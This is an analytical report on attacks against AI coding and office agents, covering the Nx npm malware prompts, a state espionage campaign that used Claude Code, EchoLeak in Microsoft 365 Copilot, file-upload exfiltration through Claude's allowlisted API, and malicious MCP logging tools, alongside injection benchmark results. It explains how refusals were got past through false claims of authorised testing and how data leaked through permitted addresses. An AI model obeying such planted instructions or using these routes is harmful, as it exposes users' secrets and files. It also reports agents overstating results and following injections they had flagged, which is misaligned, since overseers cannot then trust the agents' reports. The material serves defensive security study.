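Defences against indirect injection would therefore have done little here. A rule that restricts an agent after it reads untrusted content has no effect if the agent reads none. The useful precautions are those taken before the script runs. *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), by the security company Snyk, advises developers to configure npm not to run installation scripts. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, offers a check that rejects package versions less than two days old, on the reasoning that people detect most such attacks within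 24 hours.

### What the assistant added

*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) shows from the code that an assistant only had to write a list of file paths to a text file. The script then read each listed file and added its contents to the upload.

A few lines of ordinary code could have made a similar list. The first prompt specified the folders to search, the search depth and the name patterns to match, which is most of what a programmer would need to write that code.

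The assistant did add the ability to adapt. Paul McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, later ran the prompts on a Mac set aside for the test. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (2025), he describes how Gemini wrote a search command that failed because macOS did not support some of its options, then corrected the command and finished the search. A fixed script would have worked only if its author had anticipated the problem, which a test on a Mac would have revealed.

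The installed assistant also gave the Nx attacker access to a model through the victim's own account, whereas other malware needs another way to reach one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, which queries a model hosted online, probably with stolen access tokens. Some of the Nx attacker's attempts failed because a victim had run out of credit or the login didn't work.

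A third possible advantage was concealment. Wiz suggests that the method's novelty could help malware avoid detection, since a scanner looking for code that searches for wallets and keys may not recognise the same search written in English. In this case the benefit was small. The rest of the script was in plain text, and Gooding and colleagues report that their company's scanner flagged the packages soon after publication. StepSecurity's monitoring tool also flagged the script's calls to GitHub, because installing a package does not normally create a repository.

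Later malware has used the presence of AI tools in a simpler way that doesn't depend on a model following instructions. SiliconANGLE, reporting on Google's research in September 2026, describes a credential stealer called DUSTMAKER that puts files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Other AI tools then treat those files as ordinary clutter.

### Four prompts in about two hours

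The attacker changed the prompt between versions of the malware. The first prompt was an open request for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and credential files. The second, published about 80 minutes later, presented the search as authorised security testing and covered a much wider range of text files. It also included an instruction not to open or copy them. The third dropped the testing claim and described an ordinary search for configuration files. The last excluded source code, emphasised files that contain settings and included a request to finish the search in a reasonable time.

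Wiz describes three prompts and McCarty four. McCarty's count is better supported, because both the Nx advisory and Snyk reproduce the third prompt, which Wiz's analysis omits. Wiz's early report also lists four variants of the script. The two analyses also disagree about which versions contained which prompt. Wiz places the prompt claiming authorised testing in version 21.7.0, where McCarty found the plain file search prompt.

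McCarty ran each prompt several times with Claude and Gemini, with their permission checks switched off. He reports these success rates:

| First published (UTC) | Request | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:31 | Wallets, keys and credentials | 0% | 100% |
| 26 August, 23:54 | Text files, under a claim of authorised testing | 100% | 50% |
| 27 August, 00:17 | Configuration files, as an ordinary search | 20% | 0% |
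| 27 August, 00:37 | Configuration files, excluding source code | 50% | 50% |

The percentages are rough. The 20% comes from two successes in ten runs, but McCarty does not give the number of runs for most of the others. He gives Gemini 50% for the last prompt but mentions only five runs, and in two of them Gemini wrote the list where the malware would look for it. He does not name the model versions, and he ran all his tests on one machine.

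In McCarty's tests, Claude always refused the first prompt and always complied with the one that falsely claimed the testing was authorised. Wiz, by contrast, found that mentioning penetration testing, the usual term for an authorised attempt to break into a system, led to refusals on real victims' machines. Wiz had the assistants' answers because the malware uploaded them with everything else, but it doesn't publish a refusal rate for each prompt. Its evidence is a better guide to what happened on victims' machines, while McCarty's tests allow a cleaner comparison between prompts. It is therefore unclear whether the false claim helped the attacker.

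McCarty suspects that the attacker did no real planning and was testing his prompts on live victims. The timing and the third prompt's poor performance with both assistants are consistent with this. The attacker could have read the refusals in the uploaded data before each change, but nobody has shown that he did.

### What Wiz counted

More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this first phase of the attack, and Wiz collected the data of over a thousand of them. Its figures for the assistants have different denominators:

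| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one of the three assistants | About half | Victims |
| Refused the request | Almost a quarter | Interactions with Claude |
| Stopped by limits on which folders the assistant could use | Almost a quarter | Interactions with Gemini |
| Stole data through an assistant | Under a quarter | "Cases", which Wiz does not define |

Most of the victims who had an assistant had Claude. About 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q, with some overlap. These shares may be higher than among developers in general, because the malware could upload data only if the victim was logged in to GitHub's command-line program, and people who use one command-line program may well use others.

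The "under a quarter" in the last row is probably a share of all victims, including those who had no assistant, because Wiz found files taken with an assistant's help in 250 cases from a sample of over a thousand victims. If so, the method worked on nearly half of the victims who had an assistant.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, reported a much lower figure. It found an assistant on 33% of the compromised systems. The malware had targeted an assistant on 366 systems, and only 95 of them (26%) had a completed list of files. That percentage is similar to Wiz's, but it counts only systems with an assistant. GitGuardian published its count two days after the attack began, while data was still coming in, but neither company explains the difference.

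Even when the assistant succeeded, in many cases it searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Across more than 20,000 files taken this way, Wiz found fewer than 100 different secrets that still worked, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, the aim of the first prompt.

The malware's ordinary code collected far more secrets than the AI assistants' lists did. Wiz counts over 2,000 verified secrets exposed in the first phase. Even if that total includes the secrets from the assistants' lists, the script collected about 95% of them without a model's help. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets, about half of which were still valid when it checked.

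GitHub tokens were the most harmful of these, and almost 90% still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down. An attacker used them to make private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these repositories, from 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The consequences lasted for weeks. Datadog Security Labs reports that Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September, first used tokens that victims of the Nx attack had not replaced. The Hacker News (2026) describes a later intrusion at a company that began when an employee's editor updated Nx Console. None of this depended on the assistants, so reports that present the Nx attack mainly as AI-powered theft overstate their role.

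### Refusals and access limits

According to Wiz, refusals stopped almost a quarter of the interactions with Claude, and folder limits stopped almost a quarter of those with Gemini, which refused less often. These figures don't show that the two defences are equally effective, because they are for different assistants and Wiz doesn't report how often folder limits stopped Claude. It is more useful to compare how the two defences fail.

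Whether a model refuses depends on what it can tell from the request. McCarty's Claude would not list wallets and keys, but when told the work was authorised testing, it listed 181,071 files, including types that often contain passwords. The second request was at least as dangerous for the victim, but it looked milder because it told the assistant not to open the files. The assistant could obey that instruction fully and see only a harmless-looking part of the theft, because the script opened the files afterwards.

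GitGuardian calls the refusals "an unintentional but valuable security control". They protected some victims and hindered this attack more than the attacker can have expected. But an attacker can easily reword a request, and the same request may succeed on a second attempt, as the third prompt sometimes did with McCarty's Claude.

If an assistant can open only the project folder, an innocent-sounding request, such as a claim of authorised testing, doesn't change which files it can reach. The limit in Gemini CLI was weaker than that. In one of McCarty's runs, Gemini's file-reading tool would not open a file outside the project folder, so Gemini turned to a shell command to read it. When he repeated the same prompt, Gemini searched outside the folder and listed about 408,000 files. The limit seems to have covered the file tools but not every command the assistant could run. A sandbox enforced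 by the operating system would have covered both, so the Wiz figure probably understates what a proper access limit could do.

Even a perfect sandbox around the assistants would not have protected most of the stolen secrets, because the installation script took those itself. Sandboxing that script would have been more useful, since the same limits would normally have applied to the programs it started. Keeping fewer secrets on the machine reduces what can be stolen, whichever program does the searching. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's own account of the attack, recommends keeping access keys out of plain text files and using a credential manager.

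### Operators who misled Claude Code

The attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 also falsely claimed to be doing authorised testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

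The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude without the wider context. Each task looked legitimate on its own, as listing files did in the Nx attack. Claude used MCP servers to run ordinary security-testing programs. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

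However, the Nx malware used its victims' own assistants on their machines, whereas GTG-1002 ran Claude Code itself and directed it at other people's systems. Folder limits or a sandbox on the machine running the agent would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the attackers controlled that machine and could configure it as they liked. The remaining defences were the model's refusals, Anthropic's monitoring and the targets' own security.

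Attackers eventually got past the models' refusals. Google saw the same weakness in Gemini, which at first declined to help a China-linked attacker find flaws in a compromised system. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it gave useful answers once he described the work as part of a hacking contest. Monitoring worked better against GTG-1002, because a provider can see a pattern across many requests that no single request reveals. Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days. The Nx malware gave providers much less to detect on any one account, because it sent a single short request to each assistant it found.

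Claude also made the operators' work harder by overstating its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it reported. All these findings come from Anthropic, which had the records of Claude's use but has not published them or a detailed method for its estimate of 80% to 90%. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. These are good evidence of automation, but they show less exactly how much of the work people did.

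## Leaks through permitted network connections

The Nx malware uploaded stolen files to GitHub, a site that developers' machines contact all day, so a firewall that blocked only unfamiliar addresses would have let the upload through. The malware contained its own upload code, but a manipulated agent can leak data without an upload tool, because an ordinary web request also carries information to its recipient.

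### How a request carries data

A tool built only to fetch web pages can also send data, because it has to send the server the address of each page it requests. The part of the address after the site's name can hold almost any text, such as the words a visitor typed into a search box, and most servers keep a record of the addresses requested. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address on his own site with a password added to it, he can read the password in his server's records, even if the page doesn't exist.

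An agent may not need a tool that fetches pages to leak data. Many applications display the model's answer as formatted text, which can include images. If the model writes an image's address into its answer, the user's browser automatically requests the image, sending any data the model put in the address to the server. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Data can also leak when the agent can only choose from a fixed set of addresses. Novee showed this by encoding a secret in the choice of which files to download from Hugging Face.

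### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave that name to the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to read the private data and send it to him. If any of the three is missing, he can't steal data this way.

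A single tool can supply all three. An e-mail tool, for example, exposes an agent to text from anyone, gives it access to a private mailbox, and may let it send replies. Willison also cites an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which could read a stranger's public bug report, open the user's private repositories, and publish their contents in a proposed code change.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who wants to overwrite files, as in Cyata's attack on the Git server, doesn't need an outside connection. The trifecta also doesn't indicate how often an attack will succeed.

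According to Willison, vendors have fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data leaves. This makes sense because ordinary software controls that route, whereas nobody can reliably control how a model responds to text. But users who mix tools from different sources have no vendor to block it, and he advises them to avoid the combination. That would rule out many useful agents, including any that answers questions about a user's email and can also load web pages.

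### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's information. It searches the user's e-mail, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adds relevant passages to the model's input. Only employees can use it, but anyone can add text to what it searches by e-mailing an employee.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used such an e-mail to get data out of Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they got past four of Microsoft's protections.

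Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let the e-mail through because the instructions in it seemed to be for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information from the text it had been given and put it in the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links and images to outside sites, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. It also normally named its sources, so the e-mail included an instruction not to mention the e-mail.

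The last obstacle was the Content Security Policy on Copilot's web page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but every address under the Teams domain was, including a service that fetched any web address given to it. The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, which contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen information. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

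Copilot's page needed to show pictures from Microsoft's services, but its list of permitted image sources also included a service that forwarded requests to any server. Ravia compares Copilot to a program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler also ran this way.

"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click anything, though he did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the e-mail. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long e-mail with sections on common office topics, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in each. Ravia reports that this worked for various questions but gives no success rate. The attack could reach anything in the model's context at that moment, including the chat history and retrieved documents, but not every file the employee could open.

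Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2025-32711 in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to do anything. Both it and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, report no evidence of malicious use. Ravia does not say which step Microsoft blocked, so it is unclear whether the company narrowed the list of image sources or only repaired the earlier filters.

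A similar problem appeared in another Microsoft product in May 2026. Willison quotes a report on an agent that could send its user messages containing external images, which loaded when the user opened the message. An image address can hold only a limited amount of text, but OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create short download links that work without a login. An attacker who obtained one of these links could download the whole file.

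### Anthropic's permitted upload service

Claude can write and run programs on Anthropic's servers while it answers a question. Anthropic's help page lists several network settings for these programs, from no internet access to nearly full access. The default is "package managers only", which lets Claude install software from approved sites.

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the approved list was api.anthropic.com. This address gives other companies' programs access to Anthropic's models and to the Files API, which stores files. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Rehberger realised that an attacker could put their own key in the planted text and have Claude upload the victim's data to the attacker's account.

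Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated such a leak. The victim asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Following instructions in the document, Claude looked up the victim's most recent conversation, saved it to a file and uploaded the file with the attacker's key, so the attacker could open it in their own account. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, far more than an image address can, and Claude could make several uploads.

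The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, partly because the visible key looked suspicious. He got the attack working again by surrounding the harmful request with harmless code. He gives no success rate. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that the attack needed network access, which was on by default only for certain plans.

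Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October. The ticket was closed within an hour as out of scope because it was considered a model safety issue. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that closing the ticket had been a mistake. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to strangers, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. But few people who chose the "package managers only" setting would have guessed that it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

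The flaw was still there when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. Cowork runs on the user's computer and can use a folder the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network limits. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Cowork in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026) gives the publication date as 14 January.

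In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents. He also uploads a file he found online, presented as a guide for Claude on analysing them, which contains instructions in text too small and pale to notice. When he asks for an analysis, Claude uploads the largest file in the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for his approval. That file is a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers.

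PromptArmor carried out this attack with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, uploaded customer records after reading a malicious guide to connecting a piece of software. Using a more resistant model therefore didn't remove the danger, although one successful attack is not enough to tell how much the danger was reduced.

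In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes of the Cowork flaw, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The virtual machine did keep Claude inside the chosen folder. The network filter also followed its list correctly, but the list could only specify addresses, and Cowork needed to limit which accounts could be used.

Two days after PromptArmor's disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic has since put a proxy inside the machine to intercept outgoing requests. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the token issued for that Cowork session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch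 another address for the agent, much as Teams did in EchoLeak. Anthropic gives no date for the change, but InfoQ (2026) described it in July.

Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork, and the status of ordinary Claude chats is less clear. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) shows that the same upload route also worked in ordinary chats. Luz, a researcher at Oasis Security, used a link that opened a new chat with a prompt already filled in, part of which was invisible to the user. Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw, but the article's 27 May update still lists the remaining issues as "currently being addressed".

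Oasis Security's later report, *PromptFiction*, describes using the upload route from the Claude Desktop application. Anthropic fixed the flaw that let a link submit a prompt there without the user's review, but the report doesn't mention a fix for the upload route, and Oasis's earlier report doesn't confirm one for ordinary chats. Users who don't need Claude to install software can avoid this risk by turning off network access for the programs it runs.

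### One address shared by many customers

An entry on a network allowlist usually names a server. When a service has many customers, the server's name doesn't show whose account will receive an upload, because the key inside the request determines that. A filter that checks only the name can't distinguish an upload to the user's own account from one to an attacker's. Encryption usually hides the key, so the filter has to intercept and decrypt the request before it can check the account.

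Anthropic's servers can read the key, but they can't detect that the request comes from a computer other than the attacker's. The attacker's key is valid, and a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because that was the only place where it could check that the request used the session's own token.

Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at that address. This is a much better way to judge an entry than by whether its owner is trustworthy. Microsoft and Anthropic were both trustworthy in these cases, but the attackers used their services as any customer could.

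GitHub is a harder case because the same addresses serve both downloads and uploads. Anthropic's network guide for Claude Science lists GitHub's domains for installing packages, and notes that code Claude runs can also use them to push files to a repository. If planted text supplied a login token for the attacker's repository, a manipulated agent could probably upload private files there. Nobody has reported this attack against Claude Science, but Rehberger suspected that other entries on Claude's default list allowed something similar. A check like Anthropic's would need information about which GitHub accounts the user meant to use.

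Companies can reduce the problem for some downloads by running a mirror, their own copy of a public package collection, where outsiders normally have no account. If a company uses a mirror for Python packages, Claude Science removes the public Python sites from its list of permitted sites but keeps the GitHub addresses.

The same limitation applies to incoming requests. Companies that want to let Claude through their firewalls can allow a range of IP addresses listed in Anthropic's documentation, but all of Anthropic's services share that range. Allowing it admits "Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole", so companies have to rely on login credentials to control which requests can reach their systems.

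An allowlist may also cover only part of an agent's traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools bypass its network restrictions. PromptArmor lists separate network settings for Claude's chat application, for Claude Code on the user's machine and for Claude Code in the cloud. OpenAI's Codex also has separate settings for local and cloud use. An administrator who tightens one list may leave another unchanged.

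Allowlists are still useful because they force an attacker to find an account or forwarding service on a permitted site instead of using any server. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Claude had little reason to suspect an attack because the instruction came from its user. A network rule blocking the outside address would have stopped the upload regardless of who gave the instruction.

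### A logging tool that belonged to the attacker

An MCP server also gives an agent a way to send data out, because whoever runs the server receives the arguments of every call to its tools. A network allowlist may not block this. For example, Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine and treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine's network limits would probably not stop a local server from passing on the data it receives.

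*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents would send data to such a server. The attack assumes that the user has connected the attacker's server alongside a legitimate one, such as GitHub's, and that the application lets the agent call the attacker's logging tool without separate approval. The logging tool is malicious, but it obtains data from legitimate servers only because the agent sends it that data.

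As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker puts an instruction in the description of one of his own tools, without touching the legitimate server. The instruction tells the agent to record its work with the logging tool before it answers the user. The agent does what the user asked, then sends the attacker the user's request, the legitimate server's name and response, and the answer it is about to give the user.

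Hu and colleagues tried this with four models and 555 requests across five legitimate servers. GitHub's server handles code, Mapbox's handles maps, PayPal's handles payments, YFinance provides market data, and Playwright controls a web browser. The researchers used five versions of the planted instruction and averaged the results. An attempt counted as a success if the agent called the logging tool immediately after its last legitimate call and before its answer. The attack success rates were:

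| Legitimate server | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 62.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 84.9% |
| Mapbox | 77.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 86.6% |
| PayPal | 86.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| YFinance | 84.0% | 0% | 99.5% | 89.6% |
| Playwright | 78.7% | 0% | 100% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 scored the two zeros because it wrote its tool calls for those servers in an invalid format, which also stopped it from completing the users' tasks. The zeros are therefore not evidence that it resisted the attack. In the other 18 combinations, between 77% and 96% of the fields in successful logging calls were accurate. The rates may not hold for current models, since all four models tested date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers also saw the attack work in two ordinary applications, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not measure how often.

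The wording mattered a good deal for GPT-4o. With the GitHub server, a bare instruction to use the logging tool worked at best 12% of the time. The best version that also said when to log, why, and that the step was mandatory worked 67% of the time. Simpler instructions were enough for Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding at least 98.9% of the time on every server.

The agent's results would often have given a user little reason to suspect an attack. In 16 of the 18 working combinations, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points. This is weaker evidence that users wouldn't notice an attack on YFinance and Playwright, where the agents completed less than a quarter of the tasks even without one. GPT-5 did noticeably worse under attack on Mapbox and on GitHub, where its completion rate fell from 72% to 51%.

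Looking for suspicious descriptions did not work well. One detector missed all 100 malicious descriptions. Another flagged 91% of them, but also 86% of the harmless ones, because legitimate descriptions also tell an agent when and how to use a tool. Three other defences, tested with GPT-4o and GitHub, reduced the attack success rate only from 63% to between 55% and 60%.

Hu and colleagues suggest checking the call itself instead. The application could require separate permission before an agent passes one server's data to another, whatever the tool descriptions say. They have not tested this. The check should catch the logging calls in their experiments, but it would also interrupt a user who wanted the agent to copy an invoice from PayPal into a GitHub issue.

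## Tests of manipulation and the restrictions that limit its damage

Most of the cases so far show what a manipulated agent can do, but not how often an attacker would succeed in manipulating one. In tests published in 2026, attack success rates ranged from below 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and what the attacker knew. Some attacks succeed even at the lowest rates, so the damage also depends on what the agent can do once it complies.

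### How often agents follow planted text

Researchers long relied on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. The agent uses tools such as e-mail and a calendar, and the attacker's text arrives in the tools' results. AgentDojo has no tasks that involve coding or a graphical screen. Anthropic also reports that its models now score so well on most public prompt-injection benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

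*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The security company Gray Swan ran it with government institutes and several developers of the targeted models. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks the agent for urgent e-mails, and a marketing e-mail contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

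The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They knew which tool call they had to cause, and they could read the whole conversation up to the attack and see which tools the agent had already used. They could also try repeatedly and look at the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging. But they controlled only one passage in one source, and the attack had to succeed within a single agent turn.

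The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These rates understate how often the agents obeyed, because in nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 in between 1% and 3%. The stricter definition suits a study of concealment, but an agent that deletes a user's files does much the same harm even if it reports the deletion.

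Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the participants knew so much. Their knowledge supports that view, but the rates also include beginners' clumsy attempts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same knowledge would do better than the average. Even against Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

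Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested attacks by the same kind of attacker that Hu and colleagues studied, someone who owns an MCP server installed beside a legitimate one. The attacker controls his tools' descriptions, parameters and results but cannot change the user's messages. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models, in 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and in one setup that connected to the model directly.

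The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, but "success" covers different outcomes. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence was a call to the attacker's tool. In 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's address, and in 12.1%, a planted secret arrived there. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 3% of all tests.

The model affected the results far more than the framework did. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against such descriptions in any framework's code, and the vendors rejected all five reports they filed. They also saw Claude Sonnet 5 identify an instruction as a prompt injection and then follow it, so a warning in an agent's log is poor evidence that the agent stopped.

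### Figures from the developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Both Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, use attacks that Gray Swan collected in its competitions. They report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

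| Model | Published by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks, so their results don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both cards, did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them. Each card is better evidence of improvement over that developer's earlier model than of how the two companies rank.

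OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. However, OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

A single success rate for a model can also hide large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 attempts to manipulate the model succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

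### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan attacks in both system cards don't adapt to the model being tested. People wrote them against earlier models, and the developers replayed them against the new one. A real attacker who fails can read the refusal, change the text and try again. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others, in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

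*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on an e-mail assistant. The user asked the assistant only to read or summarise messages, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. With fixed e-mails, the success rate was 0.67%. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the e-mails and revise them after each failure, with advice from a second model that judged the assistant's response. With up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs, Claude succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

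Revision explains only part of that increase, because the attacking model's first e-mail already worked 61.4% of the time. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and information from the researchers about which claims of permission the assistant was likely to accept. The most common successful trick was a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The assistant treated an outsider's statement that the user had agreed as only a claim, but when the outsider's e-mail quoted the user as agreeing, it treated the quotation as the user's own words.

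The 96.7% doesn't apply to e-mail assistants in general, because this assistant's standing instructions told it to send messages directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. Many products would not allow that. But the best e-mails, unchanged, also worked on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

An attacker can practise on a copy of an agent that he runs himself, without alerting the victim. He benefits from practising on a strong model. In the competition data, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

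Anthropic also runs adaptive tests. For coding, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. But Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, so the comparison may overstate Opus 5's improvement. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people attack Opus 5 directly.

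Gray Swan has kept its competition going with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate three-week bounty for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### One success in many attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

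1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. An attacker who can post 100 bug reports would therefore probably manipulate, at least once, an agent that resists 99 out of 100 planted texts.

The formula is useful as a warning that repeated attempts raise the risk, but it predicts actual success rates poorly because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of especially strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

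Such a gap usually arises because the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The average rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of producing any success. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on a graphical screen came close to this. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and with extended reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Applying the formula to the average rate would have given at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

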